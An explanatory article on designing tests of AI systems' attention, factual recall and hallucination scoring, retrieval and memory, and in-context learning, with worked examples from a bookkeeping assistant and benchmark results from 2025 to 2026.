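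The ARC-AGI-3 games go further because players must work out for themselves what counts as winning. The newest models do this at least as efficiently as the human baseline when the harness preserves their reasoning. This is good evidence that they can work out what matters in a small, closed world that responds to every action. An assistant working through a client's files doesn't get that feedback, so it can ignore a crucial letter and finish the report with no signal that anything went wrong.

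A test of stimulus-driven attention checks whether a system notices something important that it wasn't told to look for. If the instructions ask the system to watch for changes in bank details, noticing such a change shows selective attention instead. The tester therefore has to keep the event out of the instructions, and preferably out of anything the developer could have trained on.

### Building a test that can

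Suppose the client's assistant receives a folder of 60 documents and a request for a one-page summary of the quarter's spending, with at most three points the owner should know. The latest invoice from a regular supplier, for £18,000, asks for payment into a new bank account. Nothing else in the folder mentions the new account. The change may be legitimate, but it is a common sign of fraud, and a good bookkeeper would raise it before anyone paid.

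1. **Plant distractors of different kinds.** Some should be plainly irrelevant, such as a staff newsletter. Others should look like the real material, such as last year's invoices from the same supplier. At least one should be vivid and trivial, such as an angry email about a £12 parking charge.
2. **Limit the answer.** An assistant that lists forty oddities will probably include the bank account, but it has left the owner to pick out what matters. With thirty oddities in the folder and room for three, choosing at random would include the account 10% of the time.
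3. **Make two control versions.** In the first, the bank account stays the same, which shows how often the assistant raises false alarms. In the second, the request mentions checking payment details, which shows whether the assistant recognises the problem when someone points towards it.
4. **Give the folder to people.** They should have the same request, the same tools and a realistic time limit.
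5. **Change the surprise.** The next folder might contain an insurance policy that expired last week. If every folder hides a new bank account, the test soon has a stated goal again.

The human baseline matters most for the unannounced change, because people miss such changes more often than they expect. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half the viewers counting basketball passes in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Expertise gives only partial protection. In a 2013 study by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla inserted into the scans. An AI system that misses half of the surprises might therefore be no worse than a person.

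The claim being tested determines which people to recruit. To judge whether the assistant can replace a bookkeeper, the tester needs to recruit bookkeepers. For a claim about AGI, Burnell and colleagues propose recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that the system outperforms.

Testing the assistant on one folder proves little, and even 20 folders give only a rough estimate. If it raises the new account in 14 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. That result wouldn't clearly show whether the assistant does better or worse than a group of bookkeepers who caught 60%.

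A second exercise can test how the assistant divides its effort. The assistant is given twelve discrepancies in the accounts but only enough time or tokens to investigate three, so that it has to choose. Three of the discrepancies involve £12,000, £9,000 and £4,000, and the other nine involve £50 each, but the assistant has to look briefly at the documents to find the amounts. The best choice covers £25,000, while choosing at random would cover about £6,400 on average.

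When the assistant fails to mention the bank account, the controls help to explain why. If it also fails when the request mentions payment details, it may not know that a changed account is a warning sign. If it succeeds only with that hint, it has the knowledge but did not notice the change or did not think it important. The assistant's working notes may show which. If it recorded the new account number there but gave one of its three points to the parking charge, it had the right information and ranked it wrongly.

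## Checking whether a system can retrieve what it knows

An AI assistant may know that a changed bank account is a sign of fraud but not think of it while reading an invoice. An AI system can recall a fact from its weights or look it up in an external store. These two methods fail for different reasons, so a tester needs to know which one produced an answer.

### How a model recalls a fact from its weights

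A model's weights contain no list of facts. Each layer of a transformer has an attention operation followed by a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately. These blocks usually hold most of the model's weights. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues traced how models answer simple factual questions. If the question is which city the Eiffel Tower is in, the early feed-forward blocks add associated information, such as Paris, iron and 1889, to the numbers that represent the last token of the tower's name. The rest of the question indicates that the answer should be a city. Attention in later layers then carries "Paris" to the end of the text, where the model produces its answer.

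Researchers can change such a fact by editing a model's weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited one middle layer so that a model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits to other layers often worked just as well, so a successful edit may not show where a fact is stored. A fact seems to be spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to many other facts.

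Larger models can store more knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, generally finds that a model's size is strongly correlated with its accuracy at recalling facts, at least among models with public weights.

Recall also depends on the form of the question. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Models are trained to predict what comes next, and most texts about the family mention the famous son first. The difficulty disappears when a sentence stating the relationship is in the context window, because the model can then read it in either direction.

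Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found a related effect in small models trained on invented biographies. Models that saw each biography in only one wording could reproduce the text but correctly answered only about 10% of questions about people they had not practised on. When the training data described each person in several ways, accuracy rose above 95%. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. A tester should ask for the fact forwards, backwards and as part of a larger task.

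### Why a model answers when it does not know

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token even if it didn't learn the relevant fact in training, whereas a database returns nothing when an entry is missing. If a user asks for a birthday, dates will be among the most likely continuations, and the model will give one unless something makes "I don't know" more likely.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a group of internal signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku that made the model decline to answer by default, and another group that responded to familiar names and switched the first group off. This mechanism works well for a famous athlete and for a completely unknown person. It fails when the model recognises a name but has not learned the particular fact, because recognising the name is enough to stop it from declining.

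Developers' incentives also contribute to overconfidence. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) blame these benchmarks for much of the overconfidence that models acquire after pre-training, following earlier work by Adam Kalai and colleagues.

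### Fluency without precision

Hendrycks and colleagues score the speed and ease of retrieval (fluency) separately from its accuracy (precision). Their fluency tasks typically allow 60 seconds, for instance to list words that rhyme with "tone", and a system has to match a typical well-educated adult. To test precision, they switch off search and ask questions, some of which have false premises. For example, they ask what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, although he never fought there. They gave GPT-5 four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for precision, the same scores as GPT-4, from two years earlier.

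To earn the precision points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. A system that declined every question would pass, so the test also needs to measure how many questions the system answers correctly.

### Choosing a score

Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Each knows 600 of the answers, and its guesses on the other 400 are right 10% of the time. The bold model guesses on 360 of the 400 and declines to answer 40. It gets 36 of its guesses right, which gives it 636 correct answers and 324 errors. The cautious model guesses on 80 and declines 320, which gives it 608 correct answers and 72 errors.

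Jackson and colleagues, who work at Artificial Analysis, use three measures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

Here c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of questions the model declined. The hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model did not get right, rather than of all questions. Google's benchmarks also use attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions the model got right, and F1, the harmonic mean (a kind of average) of accuracy and attempted accuracy.

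| Measure | Bold model | Cautious model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 60.8% |
| Errors | 324 | 72 |
| Attempted accuracy | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| F1 | 64.9% | 72.4% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.0% | 18.4% |
| Net score | 31.2 | 53.6 |

Accuracy is the only score in the table that favours the bold model. Its extra guesses produced 28 more correct answers and 252 more errors, or nine errors for each correct answer.

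The right scoring rule depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, every guess is worthwhile. The net score sets *k* at 1, so a model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. A system that assists pharmacists might need a penalty of 9, so it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. With that penalty, even the cautious model scores −40 on the test, slightly worse than a model that answers no questions, which would score 0.

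Plain accuracy is still useful for measuring what a model knows, as opposed to whether anyone should rely on it. But when a model declines a question, the test can't show whether it knew the answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page on a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when given only the questions, so their accuracy scores reflected caution as well as knowledge. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it tested again, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

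### How well current models recall facts

Models have improved greatly on the SimpleQA questions. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, at 74% and the best model it tracks at 94%, so the test no longer separates the leading models well. The models were instructed to guess, so these scores measure knowledge but not how often the models would admit ignorance.

AA-Omniscience covers that second question. It has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, and its instructions state that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right. Claude Opus 4.1 had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but the highest net score, 4.8, because it declined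 more often.

Later results show that a model can gain knowledge while becoming less cautious. Claude Fable 5.1 set a record in September 2026 with 67.2% accuracy, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. This cancelled the gain in the net score. Of the 32.8% of questions that Fable 5.1 did not get right, it answered 72.6% wrongly, which is 23.8% of all questions. Subtracting this from its accuracy gives a net score of about 43, the same as for Fable 5.

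OpenAI's models improved the same month. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its accuracy was also 4 points higher, so the lower hallucination rate did not come from withholding answers it knew.

In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on the harder set, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. The model therefore answered wrongly on more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right, when it should have declined or given a partial answer.

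Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate on the list, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is next at 8%. A model that small can't know much about 42 specialised topics, so the hallucination rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. The Gemini result shows that a leading developer can train a model to stop guessing almost completely, at least when the instructions invite it to decline.

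### Recall, search and reading compared

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on recalling facts from their weights, answering questions with a search engine, and writing long answers that stay within a supplied document. A fourth part uses images. The results date from December 2025, so they are now useful mainly for showing how scores differ between the tests.

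| Model | From memory | With search | From a supplied document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 mini recalled little but did fairly well with search, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled much more but was worse at search than either. A product's correct answers are therefore weak evidence of its model's own knowledge.

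The columns use different questions, so subtracting one from another does not measure the benefit of search. The questions are also unusually hard. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open models had all failed, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, although Wikipedia contains every answer. A model that scores 56% on such questions may still have excellent recall of ordinary facts.

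On the same test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 are a real example of the bold and cautious models. o3 answered 57.0% of all the questions correctly and declined 1.9%, while GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined 13.3%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 got 58.2%.

### Looking facts up in an external store

When a store is too large for the context window, the software has to choose which parts to load. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues named in 2020. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's handbook gives clients 30 days to pay and, two paragraphs later, gives charities 60. An employee asks the assistant when a charity's payment is due.

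1. **Splitting.** The software divides the handbook into passages of perhaps a few hundred tokens. If the cut falls between the rule and the exception, the passage about charities may read only "these clients have 60 days", with nothing to show who "these" are.
2. **Turning text into vectors.** A network called an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of often a thousand or more numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. One vector has to represent everything in the passage, so names, exact figures and the word "not" can have too little influence on it.
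3. **Ranking by similarity.** The software converts the question in the same way and compares it with every passage. The common measure is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Last year's handbook may rank above this year's, because similarity is no guide to which version is in force.
4. **Inserting the results.** The top few passages go into the context window with the question. The model may still overlook the exception, or answer from its weights because 30 days is the commoner term.

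For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *d*, the third step calculates

$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert d \rVert}$$

If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would score 0.96 against a passage at (4, 3) and 0.80 against one at (0, 5). The first passage would rank higher even if the second contained the answer.

In 2024, Anthropic measured how badly split documents affect retrieval. In its tests, 5.7% of the relevant passages were missing from the top 20 results. Adding a short explanation of where each passage came from reduced this to 3.7%, and also adding a keyword search reduced it to 2.9%. Keyword search helps because it matches exact names and codes that vector search can miss.

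Vectors also have a mathematical limit, because for a given vector length, only some combinations of passages can be the top results, whatever the question. In 2025, Orion Weller and colleagues built a collection of 50,000 short texts about what people like, with questions as simple as "Who likes apples?". Leading embedding models put fewer than 20% of the right texts in their top 100 results, while an old keyword method found over 90%.

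Web search adds other sources of error. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes daily tests in February 2026 of six models with web search, using questions drawn from BBC News reports in six languages. The paper notes that a mistaken name in the question can spoil the answer, as can a page that lacks the necessary fact or is in a language the model learned poorly. Models that can search also still need to recall knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand an acronym before it can search for it efficiently.

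A tester can find the faulty step by pasting the right passage into the conversation. If the assistant now answers 60 days, the search failed to deliver the passage. If it still answers 30, the assistant is misreading it. To rule out recall from the weights, the tester should use invented facts, such as a payment term of 53 days.

### How chat products remember their users

Memory features in chat products apply the same method to facts about the user. In 2024, OpenAI began testing a feature in ChatGPT that saved short notes, such as "is vegetarian". In 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well, and Anthropic introduced a version for Claude that combined a search of old chats with a running summary updated about once a day. Users can easily check and delete notes, but the notes contain only what the model selected. A search of old chats can recover a remark that was never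 saved as a note, provided the new question resembles it.

The best-known test of such memory is LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2024. It has 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant, and covers five abilities:

- recalling a single detail;
- combining details from several sessions;
- working out when things happened and in what order;
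- using the latest version of a fact that has changed;
- declining when the user never mentioned the matter.

Wu and colleagues also tested two products, ChatGPT and Coze, on shorter histories. GPT-4o answered about 92% of the questions correctly when it could read the whole history, but ChatGPT, using GPT-4o with its memory feature, answered only about 58% correctly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important notes as the sessions accumulated, and Coze often failed to save facts that users had mentioned only indirectly.

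Memory software has improved since then. On the standard version of LongMemEval, GPT-4o scored 60% with the full history in its context window and 71% with a memory store that the company Zep described in early 2025. A system from another company, Mastra, scored 84% with GPT-4o in 2026, and 95% with the newer GPT-5 mini. The first three results all used GPT-4o, so the memory software accounts for the 24-point gain from 60% to 84%.

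A score of 95% can hide weaknesses in a system's memory. Only 30 of the 500 questions test whether a system declines to answer when it should, so one that invented an answer to all 30 could still score 94%. The histories are also only about 115,000 tokens long, so many current models could read a whole one without any memory feature. Mohammad Tavakoli and colleagues built a harder test, BEAM, with conversations of up to ten million tokens. They found that even models with million-token context windows did worse as the conversations grew. A tester should report each ability separately and use a history too long to fit in the model's context window.

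### Whether looking something up counts as remembering

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that lookup is not a substitute for "the holistic, integrated memory required for genuine learning". In *A Scenario-Driven Cognitive Approach to Next-Generation AI Memory*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe how human memory is integrated. Recalling a familiar face also brings back feelings, conversations and places. Each act of recall changes the memory, and a reader who meets a new account of Waterloo compares it with what she learned at school and revises her view. Cai and colleagues say that AI systems store different kinds of information separately, retain irrelevant material and struggle to prioritise what is critical.

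One reply is that people use notes too. Cai and colleagues themselves describe a person trying to recall what he did on the second of last month. He works out the day of the week, thinks of his usual meetings and, if that fails, looks at the photos and chats on his phone. Few employers would say that a bookkeeper with a good filing system has a bad memory. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in 1998. They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook he always carries and trusts, and argued that the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for other people.

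The reply works for facts that someone knows to look for. But a photo helps the man on his phone because it revives a memory he already has, and Otto has to think of opening the notebook. The pharmacist's colleague could have looked up the warning at any time, but nothing prompted her to.

A tester can check for this difference in a system's behaviour. Suppose the client mentions in January that her bank will close its local branch in March. In February she asks for a plan for handling the shop's cash takings until summer. A good human assistant would probably bring up the branch. A similarity search for "cash takings" might not find the remark, because the two have few words in common, though a harness that loads all its notes every time would include it. The objection loses most of its practical force if a system makes such connections reliably across a large store. A system that retrieves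 only what the request names is still a filing system, because somebody else has to know what is in it.

### A test over several days

A test of memory across sessions needs a fact that the system could not guess, such as a company's financial year, and a question that does not mention that fact. The tester leaves the product's memory feature on, turns web search off and follows six steps.

1. **Tell.** During some other task, the client remarks that her company's financial year ends on 30 June.
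2. **Wait.** Following Hendrycks and colleagues, the client gives the assistant 48 hours' worth of unrelated work, or a week's worth after a correction. The wait should also last at least a day by the clock, in case the product updates its memory overnight.
3. **Start a new session.** The client opens a new conversation in the same account.
4. **Ask indirectly.** She asks which months the second-quarter report should cover. "When does our financial year end?" would be easier, because it repeats the words of the original remark.
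5. **Correct.** She says that the year-end has moved to 30 September.
6. **Ask again.** After another wait, she puts the same question in another new session.

The months in the answer show which fact the assistant used.

| Answer | At step 4 | At step 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October to December | Correct | The assistant used the outdated year-end |
| January to March | An unexplained error | Correct |
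| April to June, or July to September | A guess from a common calendar | A guess from a common calendar |

If the assistant asks when the year ends, it has failed to remember but has not hallucinated, and the tester should record that separately. The last session can also include a question about order ("What was the year-end before the change?") and one about something the client never said ("Which auditor did I tell you we use?"). The assistant should answer the second by saying that she has not mentioned an auditor.

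The tester should repeat the procedure with about 20 facts, some stated as instructions and others only in passing, and ask the same questions in a new account to see what the assistant guesses without any history. When an answer is wrong, the saved notes help locate the fault. If the new year-end is missing, the assistant never saved it. If both dates are there but nothing shows which is current, it saved the correction badly. If only the new date is there, the tester can paste that note into a fresh conversation, as with the handbook passage, to find out whether the software failed to load it or the model failed to work out the quarter.

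## Checking how many ways a system can learn

In the memory test, the client tells the assistant when her financial year ends. People also learn things that nobody puts into words, as the apprentice cook does by watching the chef. A system that learned only from instructions would struggle in jobs where experienced staff can't fully explain what they do.

Few existing tests measure how many ways a system can learn. In March 2026, when Google announced a $200,000 competition for new tests, Burnell and colleagues listed learning among the five abilities with the largest gaps in evaluation.

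### Six kinds of learning and their machine counterparts

The table pairs each of the six kinds of learning on the DeepMind list with the closest method in current language models. The pairings are approximate.

| Kind | What a person does | Nearest machine method | During use or only in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept formation | A child sees a few dogs and recognises the next one, whatever its breed | Pre-training gives similar things similar internal representations; examples in the context can define a new category | Both |
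| Association | A cashier learns that one customer always wants a receipt | Pre-training on words that occur together; copying earlier pairings from the context | Both |
| Reinforcement | A cook changes a sauce that customers leave on the plate | Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights; feedback as text in the context | Weight changes only in training; a weaker form during use |
| Observation | An apprentice watches the chef | Fine-tuning on records of people doing a task; a demonstration in the context | Both |
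| Practice | A pianist repeats a passage until it becomes automatic | Many attempts under reinforcement learning | Mainly in training; during use, repetition leaves the weights unchanged |
| Language | A migrant picks up words from neighbours and grammar from a class | Pre-training on text; a dictionary and grammar in the context | Both |

While a system is in use, nearly everything in the last column depends on in-context learning. The kinds of learning that psychologists separate in people are therefore, in the system, one process applied to different kinds of input. This doesn't matter under the behavioural standard, as long as the system improves with each kind of input.

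The client usually teaches her assistant by instruction, but the table has no separate row for that. In *Cumulative Learning?*, Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues want a generally intelligent machine to learn from both experience and explicit teaching. They add that in real life it is seldom clear where one task ends and another begins. A tennis player who tries squash, for example, has to work out which habits still apply.

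### How in-context learning works

Researchers have traced part of in-context learning to induction heads, which are attention heads that copy patterns. Suppose a list of invoices includes the invented company "Zelbrook Ltd". When "Zelbrook" comes up again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes "Ltd" more likely. Because the head copies from the list, it works even for names that were never in the training data.

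*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that induction heads produce in-context learning in general. These heads form during a short stage of training, when small models also become much better at using their context. No scheduled change in the training settings explained the timing, and the same thing happened with a different set of training texts. After this stage, the models became worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, as one would expect if they had begun to copy.

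But the 2022 study measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from learning a task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave 12 models ten worked examples of a task and then a new question. They disabled selected heads by replacing each head's output with its average. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads, as long as the induction heads that also had a second function were left intact.

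Function vector heads do that second job, carrying a compact representation of the task. After a model reads ten pairs of countries and capitals, these heads carry something like "give the capital". Researchers can insert that signal into a model that has seen no examples and get it to do the task. Disabling these heads sharply reduced accuracy. Some had been induction heads earlier in training, so learning to copy may help a model develop the more abstract mechanism. The largest model in the study had 7 billion weights, probably far fewer than today's leading systems.

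**Implicit gradient descent.** Within its context window, a transformer may do the equivalent of gradient descent, the method by which training adjusts the weights in small steps. Suppose the context contains pairs of inputs and answers, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and a simple predictor multiplies each input by a number w. If w starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size η on the squared errors, its prediction for a new input x is

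$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

An attention layer without softmax computes the same sum if the keys are the example inputs, the values are their answers and the query is the new input. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the prediction is 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6. This follows the doubling pattern in the examples, although the layer's weights haven't changed.

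According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues proved that one step of this kind, with some rescaling, is the best solution for a simple transformer on such problems, and that further layers can each add a step. Akyürek and colleagues found that trained transformers closely match standard statistical methods on similar tasks. The evidence is weaker for models trained on ordinary text. *Learning without training* (2025) notes that most of this work has used prompts of neat input-output pairs. In 2023, Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that the order of the examples affects a real language model differently from gradient descent, where a single step over all the examples gives the same answer in any order.

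**Bayesian inference.** On another view, the model already has many possible tasks or concepts available from pre-training, and the context shows which of them applies. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account from toy problems to large models. In symbols,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c, x)\; p(c \mid x)$$

where x is the context, y the output and c a possible concept. Take the client's dates. Suppose the model starts out thinking the month-first format nine times as likely as the day-first format, and each date in her old reports is nine times as likely under the day-first format. One date makes the odds even, and a second makes them nine to one in her favour.

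In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found support for this view. When they replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones, accuracy barely fell. The models seemed to use the examples mainly to recognise a familiar task. Other results suggest that in-context learning can do more than select among existing abilities. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" throughout the examples, and large models followed the swap while small ones mostly kept to the usual meanings. Allan Raventós and colleagues found that small transformers trained on a wide enough variety of number problems could solve problems that did not match any they had seen.

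The two accounts may describe the same thing. Ridge regression, one of the methods that Akyürek's transformers matched, gives the same answer as Bayesian inference under a common assumption about the prior, so the match supports both accounts. A judge needs to know whether a system can learn a task that it could not merely have recognised.

### Inferring a rule from feedback

Reinforcement learning in training and learning from reward in a session differ in what makes the system change. In training, the algorithm changes the weights. One common method has the model attempt a task several times and judges each attempt against the others in its group:

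$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the reward for an attempt, μ the group's average and σ its standard deviation. If four translations score 20, 30, 30 and 40, the algorithm makes the one that scored 40 more likely and the one that scored 20 less likely. During a session, feedback such as "wrong folder" reaches the model only as text. The model has to infer what to change, and no mechanism ensures that it does.

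The Wisconsin card-sorting test isolates this ability. A player matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was right. After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, gave versions of the test to 10 models and 11 people. Players had to get five correct answers in a row to complete each rule, and their score for the rule was five divided by the number of guesses they used. Someone who makes one mistake after a change and then gets five right scores 0.83 for that rule.

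The people averaged 0.78 from memory and 0.84 when they could see their past moves. The 0.84 is the fairer comparison, because the models always had their past moves in context. When the cards were described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the human range. When the cards were shown as pictures, weaker models often found the right rule and then stopped following it, or returned to one that the feedback had already ruled out.

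These results are better than what Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2025, when they gave GPT-5 no credit for "adaptation", their name for this ability. The item is worth only one point in a hundred, which leaves little room for partial credit. They also ran GPT-5 in its automatic mode, while Haznitrama and colleagues used text and picture versions with a set reasoning budget. Psychologists have used the test since the 1940s, though, so a model may have learned in training that the rule will change.

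In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) embedded the same problem in office scheduling tasks. The agent had three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked reliably. Over 90 turns, the reliable group could change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye calculated the share of tool calls that went to the reliable group after each change, then multiplied the shares together. An agent that split its calls equally between the reliable group and one other would score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 after three changes.

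| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to reuse what last worked and switch after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the turns after a switch to a group that had never worked before, so its low score doesn't mean that it kept using a broken tool. It often called all three groups, which is a reasonable precaution when calls use few resources, but also means that it wasn't using the feedback to narrow its choice. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to settle on one group early and stay there, so it did very well or very badly depending on which group that was. The extra instruction shows that GPT-5.5 can apply the right strategy, but not that it would find the strategy for itself, so a tester should report the results with and without the instruction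 separately.

### Learning a language from a book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, barely appears on the web, so a model can have learned little of it in pre-training. In a test introduced in 2023, a model receives a grammar book, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 sentences paired with their translations. It then translates new sentences. The usual score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a correct one.

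*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports a score of 45.8 for translation into Kalamang in the first study and 59.1 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book in its context. A person who had learned from the same materials scored 57.0, and the paper describes Gemini's result as better than human. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes both studies as finding that models fell short of the human. One learner and a two-point difference on a rough measure aren't enough to show whether Gemini translates better than a person.

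It is also unclear which parts of the book the models learned from. Seth Aycock and colleagues found in 2024 that nearly all the benefit came from its translated sentences and little from its explanations of grammar. Petty and colleagues therefore invented pairs of languages and gave the model only the rules and vocabulary, with no example translations. They counted a translation as correct only if every word was right.

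GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so it can learn from rules alone. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from 25 rules towards the several thousand needed for something like a human language. Changing the word order made no significant difference. The most common errors included choosing the wrong word from the list and leaving a word untranslated, which suggests that GPT-5 struggled more to keep track of so many rules than to understand them. It got nothing right when the invented language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks. The study had no human participants, and few people could apply thousands of rules without a mistake.

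Training can improve this kind of learning. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to translate several rare languages with dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages in its context. They then tested it on five languages from other families. Reinforcement learning raised its average translation score (chrF) from 18 to 27. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct translations lowered the score to 9, although the fine-tuned model did better on the languages it had trained on. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at using a language guide, while fine-tuning had mostly taught it particular languages. A score of 27 still indicates poor translation.

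### Learning from demonstrations and exploration

The ten-example tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's study give a model questions and answers. A demonstration of a procedure also shows the steps in between, and the learner has to work out which steps are essential and which are incidental to that occasion. In 2025, Guangyi Liu and colleagues tested learning from demonstrations on smartphone tasks. With one human demonstration of a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 19.3% to 51.7%.

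That is a large gain for a single demonstration, but their system first converted the recording into a written description, so the model that carried out the task may have learned from something close to instructions. To test learning from observation directly, a tester would give the system a raw recording in which the demonstrator takes a step by mistake and then undoes it, and check that the system leaves that step out. Learning from observation remains the least tested of the modes covered here, at least for the leading models of late 2026.

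Exploration is in better shape, judging by the newest models' results on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### How much experience it takes

Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

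Evolution must explain part of the gap between the child and the network, because a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts from random weights. But it can't explain the whole gap. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 750 megabytes, which is less than a tenth of the size of Qwen3-4B's weights. A baby adopted abroad also learns the language of its new home, so the genes can't contain the words or grammar of any one language. Evolution could have supplied a better way of learning, along with a readiness to pay attention to speech, faces and objects.

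Another objection is that words are only part of a child's experience. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. But children who are blind from birth learn to speak well, so vision can't be essential to learning language from so few words. The comparison also leaves out what the model learns from its 27 trillion words, including dozens of languages and more law and chemistry than any 13-year-old knows.

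It is more useful for a judge to compare an adult and an already pre-trained model on the same new task. This is closer to Chollet's definition, which takes prior knowledge into account. Compared this way, the gap is much smaller and sometimes disappears. The best models need about as many guesses as people to find a card-sorting rule, and Gemini 1.5 Pro used the same Kalamang materials as the human learner. Pre-training is still a very inefficient way to reach this level, which matters most for skills that no one has written about at length.

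### Making sure the task is new

If a model can already answer the test questions before the lesson, its score will look like very fast learning. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets to keep solutions out of the training data. The model may still have trained on similar questions, so a tester can do four more things.

- **Invent the content.** Petty and colleagues generated new vocabularies, so no model could have memorised them. The word orders were still those of real languages, so the structure was only partly new.
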